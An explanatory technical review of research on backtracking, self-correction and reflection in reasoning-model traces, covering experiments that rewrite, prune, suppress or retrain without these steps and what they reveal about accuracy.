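# Removing backtracking and self-correction from reasoning traces: what it shows about model accuracy

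## Reasoning traces, backtracking and the ways to remove it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it gives a final answer. This reasoning is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. On a hard mathematics problem, a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and much of it does not lead straight to the answer. The model starts on an approach and drops it, writes "wait", rechecks a sum, or tries a second method. Researchers have cut these detours out of traces, stopped models from producing them, added more of them, and trained models without them to test whether they help a model reach correct answers.

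OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models widely known in 2024, but OpenAI published neither the model's traces nor its training recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 with its traces visible, so many of the experiments use R1 or smaller models trained on its output. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, annotated 400 of R1's traces and found a regular order. The model restates the problem, works through to a first answer, rechecks that answer one or more times, and then gives a final answer. One grade-school problem asks for the total number of bolts in a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 reaches the correct total of 3, then re-examines the phrase "half that much" three times before answering 3.

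### How models come to write long traces

One route is reinforcement learning, which here means training by reward for correct answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure for a first model, R1-Zero. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and for the required layout, and never judges the reasoning. Each attempt *i* then gets a score relative to its group:

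*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 have the required layout, each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely and the text of those with negative scores less likely. The score applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless check inside a successful trace gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

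During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. Guo and colleagues counted uses of ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start, though some of that increase may be due to the longer responses.

The other route is distillation, which means training one model on text written by another. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of them with reasoning, and kept only reasoning responses with correct answers. It then trained six smaller models on these examples. A distilled model therefore learns to imitate another model's search, including the backtracking.

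Models learn much of the vocabulary of backtracking by imitation. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that began from models which hardly used the word, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. Part of the gain is probably due to format, since one starting model scored 10.8% under its prompt template before training and 91.4% after. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using the word when developers trained them on reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning can still increase the use of "wait" in a model that already uses it. In the open model OLMo-3, it raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13 per thousand tokens.

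### Four kinds of non-linear step

Backtracking is abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point. Self-correction is replacing a wrong step with a right one within the same trace. Reflection is checking or reconsidering earlier work, whether or not anything changes. Side exploration is trying an alternative route that the final solution does not use. Together, these are the non-linear steps.

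A small invented example contains all four. The task is to find the fourth vertex of a rectangle in the complex plane, given the other three: 5+10i, 7+2i and 11+3i. A number *a*+*b*i marks the point *a* across and *b* up. Two sides meet at a right angle when their dot product, which is the product of their horizontal parts plus the product of their vertical parts, is zero.

1. Suppose the right angle is at 5+10i. Then the fourth vertex is (7+2i) + (11+3i) − (5+10i) = 13−5i.
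2. Wait, the sides from 5+10i are 2−8i and 6−7i. Their dot product is 12 + 56 = 68, not 0. So the right angle is not there. Back to the three vertices.
3. Try 7+2i. The sides are −2+8i and 4+i, with dot product −8 + 8 = 0. The right angle is at 7+2i.
4. Alternatively, the diagonals are equal, so the fourth vertex lies at squared distance 85 from 7+2i. That is one equation for two unknowns. Adding a side is quicker.
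5. (5+10i) + (4+i) = 9+10i. No, 10 + 1 is 11, so 9+11i.
6. Let me verify. The midpoint of 5+10i and 11+3i is 8+6.5i. The midpoint of 7+2i and 9+11i is 8+6.5i. They match.
7. The fourth vertex is 9+11i.

Line 1 is a false start, and line 2 backtracks from it. Line 4 is a side exploration, line 5 contains a self-correction, and line 6 is a reflection that changes nothing. The labels overlap. The check that leads to the backtrack in line 2 is also reflection, and line 4 ends with a small backtrack.

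A linear rewrite is a version of the trace that runs straight from problem to answer, with the non-linear steps taken out:

> The sides that meet at 7+2i are −2+8i and 4+i. Their dot product is −8 + 8 = 0, so the right angle is at 7+2i. The fourth vertex is (5+10i) + (4+i) = 9+11i.

The trace is complete as a proof, but to start at the correct corner, its writer had to know already that this corner worked (the hindsight problem).

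The survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) defines the same contrast formally. A short linear chain is a sequence of steps *n*₁ → *n*₂ → … → *n*ₖ in which each step leads only to the next and no step occurs twice. In long reasoning, a step may have several successors (exploration), and a later step may return to an earlier one (reflection).

Published definitions are looser than this one and differ from one another. The labelling instructions in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) treat backtracking and self-correction as the same thing, while those in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) count any idea or calculation that the model abandons or corrects. The slip in line 5 is a backtrack under either definition. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) use a broader category, "review", which also includes the idle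 check in line 6. Backtracking rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### A source of the gains, or mostly habit

DeepSeek's researchers saw backtracking as part of what made their model good. Their best-known example is the "aha moment", which came while an intermediate version of R1-Zero was solving an equation with nested square roots. The model had squared both sides to reach a fourth-degree polynomial when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began again from the original equation. DeepSeek printed the trace only as far as the restart, without the answer, so the example doesn't show whether starting again helped.

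*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for this view. The researchers gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. (For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen checked its work and backtracked from the start, while Llama hardly did either. When the researchers briefly trained Llama on example traces containing these habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. Extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement, because control models first trained on empty traces, or on placeholder text of matching length, stayed at roughly 30–35%. Example traces that contained the habits worked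 as well with wrong answers as with right ones.

This is causal evidence about how 3-billion-parameter models learn a game that consists almost entirely of search, but it does not show that a finished trace needs its backtracking. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing verdicts such as "too high" but kept searching, trying one combination after another until one fitted. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in models that first trained on traces resembling a conversation, with questions and disagreement. Under reinforcement learning, these models improved faster, mainly in the early stages, than models that first trained on monologues.

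On the opposing view, most non-linear steps are waste, or a writing habit that models pick up from their training data. Kou and colleagues' 17 runs fit this view, at least for the word "wait". So do R1's results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, where Marjanović and colleagues found that they could remove nearly half of its output tokens without a substantial loss of accuracy. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, added a length penalty to the reward, milder on harder problems, and got better scores from traces 30–50% shorter. Some detours may even lower accuracy. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compares complete traces with traces cut at the first point where the model already has the right answer. The cut traces score higher because models sometimes reach the answer and then reason their way out of it. Making that cut requires knowing the right answer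 in advance, so the comparison measures the accuracy models lose by reasoning past the answer and is not a usable method.

The two views are easier to reconcile than their advocates suggest, because "needing" a detour can mean two things. A model may need to try the corner at 5+10i to discover that the right angle is elsewhere. After that, it may no longer need the attempt in its trace. Gandhi and colleagues' result concerns the first kind of need, and most of the evidence of waste concerns the second.

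### Why counting backtracks does not settle it

Harder problems cause both more backtracking and more errors, so it is hard to tell how backtracking affects accuracy by counting backtracks in ordinary traces and checking which traces end in right answers. Feng and colleagues warn about this confound. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 repeats itself more as problems get harder, and Kim and colleagues found more questioning and more shifts of perspective on problems that other models tend to get wrong.

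A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that on easy problems a model is right in 80% of traces without backtracking and 90% with it, and on hard problems in 20% without and 30% with. Suppose also that the model backtracks in 20 of 100 easy traces and 80 of 100 hard ones. When the two sets are pooled, traces without backtracking are right 68% of the time and traces with it 42%. Backtracking then appears to lower accuracy by 26 points, even though traces with it are 10 points more accurate on both easy and hard problems.

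In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used a separate language model to detect mid-trace changes of strategy in 723,200 traces from a small Qwen model. Accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in those without. But the traces came from three tasks: crossword clues, mathematics and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour. The model almost never solved Rush Hour, and it shifted most often there. By their figures, about five in six of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, so the pooled gap largely reflects which task the model was given.

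The same issue arises within each subject. In mathematics, shifted traces were 18.35 points less accurate than the rest, but the estimated gap shrank to 8.3 points once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual problems. In crosswords, shifted traces were 10.5 points more accurate before the same adjustment, and no statistically reliable effect remained after it. Shifting may not have caused even the 8.3-point gap in mathematics, because on any given problem the model has more reason to change course when an attempt has already gone wrong.

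Other counts associate backtracking with higher accuracy. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in internal states without writing words, and defines a backtrack as a switch from one sustained leading answer to another that becomes final. Cases with a backtrack were 34% more accurate. The paper concludes that the model is more accurate because it revises, but this figure, like the others, is an association. Counting backtracks also leaves out when they occur. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 traces on AIME problems and found that early, isolated repairs were often compatible with right answers, whereas wrong traces more often had backtracks that clustered late.

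Researchers also can't use a single correction for difficulty on every set of problems. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that trace length tracks problem difficulty to some extent on problems close to the training data, but not on problems with a different structure.

### Seven ways to intervene

Researchers therefore use ablation, which means removing a component to see what changes, and also do the reverse, adding the component on purpose. They use seven interventions, which act at different times. Rewriting a trace happens after the model has found its answer, while banning the word "wait" changes how the model searches for one.

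- Rewrite: researchers replace a whole finished trace with a linear rewrite.
- Delete and continue: they cut out a failed branch, a run of steps that the trace itself later abandons, and have the model write a continuation from the prefix that remains.
- Suppress: they stop the model from producing "wait" and similar words, or from backtracking, while it writes.
- Add: they insert "wait" where the model was about to finish (as in budget forcing), or plant an error for it to find.
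- Stop early: they end the trace at a chosen point and make the model answer from what it has.
- Change the opening word: they fix the first word of the trace, since "Okay" tends to set off backtracking and "To" a linear solution, as *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found.
- Retrain: they train a model on traces without some or all of the non-linear steps and compare it with one that trained on the originals.

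## Rewriting whole traces in linear form

Researchers have used linear rewrites in two ways. Some train a model on many rewrites and then test it on new problems. Others give a model a complete rewrite and ask it to answer the same problem. The rewrite usually states the answer, so only the first test requires the model to solve the problem itself. The two tests can therefore give very different impressions of how much backtracking matters.

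### Training on linear rewrites

In the most direct experiment, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (*MiraMind*, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Mindora on mental health tasks, such as naming the thinking error in a client's statement, judging the severity of depression from a social-media post and answering psychiatry exam questions. They selected questions that a base model had got wrong and used a verifier to search for better reasoning. They then rewrote this reasoning as a short explanation without backtracking, running from the evidence through the inferences to the judgement. They trained Mindora on these explanations and then with reinforcement learning. They trained a comparison model in the same way but without the rewriting.

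On a scale from 0 to 1, Mindora averaged 0.693 across 13 datasets and the comparison model averaged 0.647. Mindora scored higher on ten of the 13, but more than a third of the total difference comes from one set of 89 questions about medical research, where the scores were 0.844 and 0.631. Besides making the traces linear, the rewriting made the evidence explicit, and Mindora's own traces had about five steps, compared with ten for the comparison model. These tasks also require little search. A model that backtracks over a short post is probably switching between two labels, and it may well do better if it has learned to settle on one.

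Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, ran a much larger experiment and got the opposite result. Two large models, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each produced about 280,000 traces with correct answers. Two other models, given each question, trace and answer, then wrote a shorter trace that kept the essential steps. They were told to be brief, with no mention of backtracking, but the rewrites averaged between 9% and 21% of the original length, which leaves little room for it. The researchers trained four smaller models, the students, on either the originals or the rewrites.

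The students trained on original traces scored higher overall in all 14 comparisons. These are the results, in per cent, for students that learned from Qwen's traces and had all their weights trained:

| Student | Original traces | Rewrites by Llama-3.3-70B | Rewrites by Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
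| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |

The three larger students lost the most in medicine, at 4.7 to 8.5 points. If missing backtracking were the main cause of the gap, mathematics should have suffered more than subjects that depend on recall. Griot and colleagues suggest that medical traces contain many drug names, doses and contraindications, so a rewriter that shortens them removes facts. In mathematics, one student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 70.2% after training on Llama-3.3-70B's rewrites, compared with 67.1% after training on the originals, because the originals had taught it to write long traces that often hit the limit of 8,192 tokens before reaching an answer.

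The experiment also contains few problems that require much search. About nine in ten of Qwen's traces came from two collections, one of medical exam questions and one of algebra word problems. The conflict with the Mindora result is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Both experiments drew on the medical collections MedQA and MedMCQA. On the psychiatric questions from those collections, Mindora beat its comparison model by about three questions out of 121 and five out of 446.

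### Losing length and losing detours

Griot and colleagues' rewrites were more linear than the original traces and also much shorter. Since each student went through its training set once, the smallest student trained on 635 million tokens of Qwen's original traces but 102 million or 74 million tokens of rewrites. To hold the amount of text constant, the researchers also cut Qwen's original traces to the length of Ministral's rewrites and trained students on these fragments. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fragments were clearly worse than the rewrites. For Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, they were about as good as Ministral's rewrites, though these students then wrote longer traces. No student trained on fragments did as well as one trained on the full originals.

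A complete short solution is therefore often better training material than an equally short piece of a long one. It is harder to isolate what the detours add to a full-length trace, and an experiment in *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds open training sets for reasoning models, shows why. *OpenThoughts* removed the self-reflection from 12,000 traces, which reduced their average length from 11,593 tokens to 328. It also made three other training sets by discarding traces above a certain length and leaving the rest intact. These traces are short but still contain their reflection.

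| Training traces | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11,593 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 | 51.4 |
| Reflection removed | 328 | 5.0 | 61.8 | 31.5 | 19.2 | 26.3 |
| Intact, up to 2,048 tokens | 1,343 | 16.7 | 70.2 | 32.3 | 26.9 | 34.2 |
| Intact, up to 4,096 tokens | 2,305 | 18.3 | 74.6 | 42.6 | 31.7 | 39.9 |
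| Intact, up to 8,192 tokens | 4,775 | 22.0 | 79.6 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 42.3 |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The reported averages do not match the averages of the four columns, so they probably include other benchmarks.

Removing the reflection halved the average score, and the researchers conclude that reflection and long reasoning are both essential. But the traces in the second row are probably not linear rewrites. The researchers describe the method as removing keywords such as "wait" and "but wait". Deleting a few words cannot shrink a trace by 97%, so the procedure must also have deleted much of the surrounding text. Unlike a linear rewrite, this kind of deletion can remove the successful attempt, which often begins after a "wait". For example, cutting the rectangle trace at its first "wait" would leave only the false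 start, with its wrong answer of 13−5i.

The results from the intact short traces suggest that much of the damage is unrelated to reflection. The set averaging 1,343 tokens contained plenty of reflection, yet models trained on it still lost 17.2 of the 25.1 points. They scored barely higher than the model trained without reflection on GPQA (32.3 against 31.5), but much higher on AIME (16.7 against 5.0).

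Length may not account for all of the 17.2 points, because discarding long traces also makes the training set smaller and removes the hardest problems. Some of the remaining 7.9 points may also come from length rather than reflection, since the traces without reflection are only a quarter as long as the shortest intact set.

*R1-Compress* (2025) compares its method with CoT-Valve, an earlier method that also shortens traces. R1-Compress compresses each trace chunk by chunk and keeps, on average, six more reflection steps per trace than CoT-Valve, as counted by words such as "wait" and "alternatively". A 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.0% on MATH-500 after training on full traces, 84.8% with R1-Compress and 77.4% with CoT-Valve. On AIME 2024, the scores were 30.0%, 25.7% and 15.0%. These results fit the view that reflection is worth keeping, but the two methods also differ in how they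 shorten the rest of the trace and in how much they shorten it.

A cleaner experiment would train one model on original traces and another on linear rewrites of those traces that are the same length and spell out every calculation on the successful route. None of these studies includes that comparison.

### Rewording as a control

Rewriting a trace in linear form changes its wording as well as its structure, and unfamiliar wording may be harder for a student model to learn from. An experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps to separate the two changes, because it reworded traces but kept their backtracking. Its purpose was to test whether the model's phrasing carried hidden information. The experimenters took 10,000 correct mathematical traces from an early checkpoint (a version saved during training), had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them, and trained the base model underlying Claude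 3.7 Sonnet on the result.

On MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, this model was almost exactly as accurate as one trained on the original traces. Each figure had a sampling error of about one percentage point. When the experimenters repeated the comparison with weaker base models, accuracy was much lower but again similar for original and reworded traces. Rewording each trace in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, gave slightly worse results. So rewording alone does little harm to accuracy, at least when a capable model does it and keeps the backtracking. If a linear rewrite of such traces greatly reduced accuracy, the change in wording would be unlikely to explain the drop by itself.

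The experimenters also trained models on traces without useful content. A model trained on empty traces did poorly, and so did one trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. The benefit of a trace therefore does not come only from having more tokens to compute with. In a third test, on one of the weaker base models, deleting a random 5% of the words in the traces lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it a great deal. This is a reason for caution about the *OpenThoughts* result, because crude deletion can make a trace worse for training regardless of what it removes.

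The paraphraser changed the meaning of at least one trace. The model had correctly found that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then paused to double-check. The paraphraser replaced the pause with "This is wrong" and kept the double-check. The student learned to do this too, and sometimes wrote "This is wrong" after a correct step. Accuracy on MATH hardly changed, so the student could evidently tolerate some false statements of this kind. It may have learned to treat the phrase as a signal to check again, regardless of its literal meaning, though the experiment did not test this.

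### Answering from a finished rewrite

In the other use of a rewritten trace, a model reads it and gives the answer. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, prepared their traces in four steps:

1. They split the trace into pieces at words and phrases such as "Wait", "So" and "Therefore".
2. A language model read the pieces in order. It either added each piece to a graph as a new node or merged it into an existing one. It labelled a node "progress" if it moved the solution forward and "review" if it checked, restated or undid earlier work. It also drew an arrow to each node from the earlier nodes whose results it used.
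3. A program deleted some of the review nodes. Let *B*(*v*) be the number of later nodes that one can reach from node *v* by following the arrows, and let *d*(*v*) be the number of arrows on the shortest path from the start to *v*. The program deleted a review node if *B*(*v*) < 2, which means that almost nothing depended on it, or if *d*(*v*) was more than 0.9 times the depth of the final node, which means that it came very late.
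4. They turned the remaining nodes back into running text.

In the rectangle trace, these rules would delete the midpoint check near the end, because only the final answer comes after it. They would keep the check that exposed the wrong corner, because the rest of the solution follows from it. The false start would probably count as progress, and the rules never delete progress nodes, so the pruned trace would have fewer unused checks but may still backtrack. On average, pruning reduced the number of review nodes from 16.8 to 4.5, left about 11 progress nodes, and shortened the text by 31%.

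The researchers then took 1,000 random examples and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the small models trained on R1's output, answer each problem eight times from each version of its trace. It was right 98.95% of the time with full traces, 93.70% with pruned traces, and 73.60% with traces cut to the same length as the pruned ones. They also measured how well the eight answers agreed by summing the squares of each distinct answer's share. If six answers agree and the other two agree on something else, the score is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The average scores were 99.6% for full traces, 90.7% for pruned traces and 69.1% for cut traces.

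Yuan and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves the core of the reasoning. The 20-point gap in the comparison with the cut traces is weaker support for this than it appears. They describe those traces as "truncated from the beginning", which leaves it unclear which end they removed. If they kept the opening, many cut traces would have lost the answer, and that would explain most of the gap. The five-point loss from pruning may mean that some reflection is useful to a reader, or that the pruning sometimes removed a necessary step. People who checked a sample of 100 nodes found that the language model had labelled 15% of the progress nodes as review.

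The researchers then trained models on the pruned traces. After two further stages of training that favoured short answers, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.95% on average across five mathematics benchmarks, up from 59.72%, using 43% fewer tokens. The later stages contributed to both changes, so the final scores do not isolate the effect of pruning.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a trace a model needs in order to read off the answer. The researchers damaged finished traces in many ways and tested three models, each on its own traces. A model that can write freely after reading a trace can solve the problem again, so for their main results they made the model complete the words "Thus, the answer is". With no trace at all, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 46.3% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 when it could write freely and 0% when it had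 to complete those words. Yuan and colleagues give no score without a trace, so it is hard to tell how many of their 1,000 problems the model could have solved unaided.

Shuffling the lines of a trace made almost no difference on AIME. OLMo-3.1-32B stayed at 78.0%, GPT-OSS-120B went from 91.3% to 90.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 88.7% to 89.7%. On GPQA, two of the models were unaffected and the third lost 2.5 points. On the programming benchmark CodeElo, shuffling lowered the three models' scores by 9.6, 6.9 and 2.5 points, perhaps because a program's own lines have to stay in order. The loss of under half a point reported in the abstract therefore does not hold for programming.

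The researchers then hid parts of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on AIME, where every answer is a whole number:

| Change to the trace | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3 |
| All letters masked | 96.0 |
| All letters deleted | 90.0 |
| All letters deleted and lines shuffled | 83.3 |
| Every occurrence of the answer masked | 73.3 |
| All letters and the answer deleted | 58.7 |
| All digits masked | 0.0 |

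Masking the letters removes every "wait" and "alternatively", but the model could still give the answer. Masking the digits reduces accuracy to zero, but this result is less significant because it also hides the answer. The 73.3% accuracy with only the answer hidden is more informative, because it shows that the model could usually recover the answer from the rest of the trace. This can be easy. In one of the paper's examples, the problem asks for the sum of certain number bases and the trace contains the line "21+49 = 70", so with the 70 hidden, the model only has to add two numbers.

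The models were not simply copying the most frequent number either. GPT-OSS-120B still scored 91.3% when Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." three times as often as the true answer occurred. However, a number with no calculation behind it is easy to dismiss. A wrong answer in a failed branch comes with a worked argument and could distract the models more.

If a model can pass a test with the trace's lines shuffled and all the words removed, the test is a poor way to judge how the reasoning should proceed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only how models extract an answer from a trace, and that whether a model could generate its reasoning in such a sparse form is still an open question.

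### The hindsight problem

Even if a model answers correctly every time it reads a linear rewrite, we can't conclude that the backtracking in the original was unnecessary. The rectangle trace shows where that inference fails.

1. The original solver had to find the corner with the right angle, and tried a wrong one first. The writer of the linear rewrite already knew the result.
2. A model that reads the rewrite receives the choice of corner for free. It only has to repeat the answer or finish the arithmetic.
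3. Its success therefore shows that a reader can do without the record of the failed attempt. It does not show that the solver could have done without the attempt.

The advantage of knowing the right choices in advance depends on the problem. A solver that picked a corner of the rectangle at random, and could not go back, would be right one time in three. If a longer problem had five such choices, with three options each and only one successful combination, random picking would succeed one time in 243. A solver that was right 90% of the time at each choice would get through all five without a mistake 59% of the time. The linear rewrite would look the same in every case, so readers can't tell from it how lucky or skilled a solver would have had to be to write it without backtracking.

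The argument also doesn't show that the failed attempt was necessary. Somebody who sketched the three points would probably see the right angle at once, and a strong model may also choose the correct corner without writing anything down. The hindsight problem means only that reading tests can't determine whether the attempt was needed.

Training tests avoid part of the difficulty, because nobody gives the student the right route on a new problem. Hindsight still enters through the training data. Griot and colleagues kept only traces with correct answers, sampling again when a model got a question wrong, and then showed the rewriter the answer. Xiao and colleagues used a verifier to find good reasoning before rewriting it in linear form. In both cases, the student never saw most of the search. It saw a series of correct choices with no sign of how anyone had arrived at them, and it may have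 learned to choose just as confidently when it had no grounds for its choices.

The scores are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. In the *OpenThoughts* experiment, the model trained without reflection kept almost three-quarters of its MATH-500 score but less than a sixth of its score on the harder AIME problems. We would expect this pattern if hard problems require search, but also if they simply require long solutions.

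### Rewording an unfinished trace

One way to reduce the role of hindsight is to rewrite only the beginning of a trace and make the model work out the rest. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took problems that all the models had solved, cut each model's trace at points between 10% and 90% of its length, and had another model reword everything before the cut. The original model then continued from the reworded text, eight times for each trace.

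The researchers had not asked for a linear rewrite, but the rewording made the text more linear. About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, compared with about 7% in the reworded openings. The rate stayed near 8% in the 20 sentences that followed, so the models continued in the more confident style. Seven of the nine models wrote traces 22% to 62% shorter than before, while the other two wrote traces more than three times as long. The models still solved most problems, but rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the other six changes in the study, which included inserting false facts and unrelated Wikipedia passages.

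von Recum and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing doubt, which they regard as a mechanism for recovering from errors. Placed beside the Claude result, their finding makes a suggestive pair, since rewording did little harm where the backtracking survived and some harm where expressions of doubt became rarer. But the Claude students had trained on the new style, whereas these models met it without warning in the middle of a problem. That may be enough to disturb them. In an exploratory test on Claude, merely asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no rewording at all, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%.

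A further test gives the doubt explanation modest support. On logic problems, the researchers added the word "Wait" after the reworded opening and measured the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations were right. This share rose by 3.0 percentage points when the opening covered the first 10% of the trace, but by only 0.2 points when it covered 90% and little remained to be worked out.

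## Deleting failed branches and letting the model continue

Deleting text from an unfinished trace and letting the model continue avoids much of the hindsight problem, because the shortened trace doesn't contain the answer and the model still has to find it. Feng and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, used this method to test whether failed branches harm the reasoning that follows them. They had first analyzed thousands of traces and found that those with a smaller share of failed steps were more often right.

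### Turning a trace into a graph

To count failed steps, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended reasoning switched off, convert each trace into a graph much like Yuan and colleagues', with a node for each distinct step and arrows to the later steps that use it. Claude coloured successful steps blue and failed attempts pink. The Failed-Step Fraction (FSF) is then:

FSF = number of failed nodes / number of all nodes

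The rectangle trace might give eight nodes: the problem statement, the guess that the right angle is at 5+10i, the dot product that rules this out, the right angle at 7+2i, the idea about the diagonals, the addition that gives 9+11i, the midpoint check and the final answer. If the guess and the idea about the diagonals are pink, the FSF is 2/8 = 0.25. If Claude also treats the dot product as part of the failed attempt, the FSF is 3/8, or about 0.38. The value depends partly on how Claude divides and colours the trace. The linear rewrite has an FSF of 0.

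A failed step in this sense is one that the trace abandons, whether or not it is wrong. A solver that settled on 13−5i and never noticed the mistake would have an FSF of 0 and a wrong answer. A trace may also abandon an idea that would have worked. *ARBOR* (2026), a method for locating failures in long traces, distinguishes abandoning a branch after ruling it out from abandoning it before deciding whether it works.

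The rules for drawing arrows also leave out one way a failed attempt might help. Claude had to attach each new attempt to the point where the failed one had started, never to the dead end. In the rectangle trace, the dead end rules out one corner and leaves only two to try, but the graph doesn't show this contribution.

Feng and colleagues checked their separate labels for "review" against human labels on 30 traces and found about 90% agreement. For the graphs, they report that Claude's code always compiled and that the diagrams generally matched the traces. This is weaker evidence that the right nodes are pink than agreement with human labels would be. Other researchers have since adopted the measure. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to mark failed steps using almost the same instructions.

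### Comparing traces of the same question

Feng and colleagues studied ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini and several sizes of Qwen3. They used 300 American mathematics competition problems from HARP, 50 from each of its six difficulty levels, and all 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Each model wrote 16 traces per question, for a total of 4,800 in mathematics and about 3,200 in science.

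Because they had several traces per question, they could control for question difficulty. They subtracted the question's average FSF from each trace's FSF, did the same with correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and correlated the differences. For example, a trace with an FSF of 0.4 counts as having few failed steps if the question's average is 0.5, but many if the average is 0.1. They left out questions that a model always or never got right, since these have no mix of right and wrong traces to compare. A second statistical model, with a separate baseline for each question, gave closely matching results.

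Traces with a lower FSF were more accurate in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. In most models, shorter traces and traces with a smaller share of review were also more accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception on mathematics, where its traces with more review were more often right, although those with a lower FSF were still more accurate. The two measures can differ in this way because review includes useful checks, whereas the FSF counts only the steps that the model gave up on.

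The correlations were most consistent on the three hardest levels of HARP. They were mixed on easier problems, where some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces and more review. The position of the first failed step made little difference, although Rezazadeh and Davoodi found late clusters of backtracks in wrong traces.

Comparing traces of the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but failed steps may still result from earlier trouble rather than cause it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) offers some evidence compatible with this. Models proposed new hypotheses more often in wrong traces than in right ones, and did so later, on average 47% of the way through compared with 35%. The paper suggests that models may turn to speculative ideas after earlier attempts fail.

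### Fewer backtracks in correct traces

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, reached a similar result by counting words. They had four models answer each question 20 times and counted ten words and phrases that often accompany a change of direction, including "wait", "alternatively", "hmm" and "but". These are the average counts per trace:

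| Model | Mathematics, correct | Mathematics, incorrect | GPQA-Diamond, correct | GPQA-Diamond, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 106 | 269 | 89 | 107 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95 | 352 | 92 | 173 |
| QwQ-32B | 182 | 269 | 152 | 241 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 188 | 323 | 122 | 237 |

The gaps are large, but these averages pool easy and hard questions, and "but" often appears in sentences where the reasoning doesn't change direction. Wrong traces are also longer, so they have room for more of every word. When Hassid and colleagues compared traces of similar length, correct ones still had fewer of the listed words in almost every case. The exception was DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, where the words appeared about once every 92 tokens in correct traces and once every 102 in incorrect ones. Its higher count in wrong traces therefore reflects their length.

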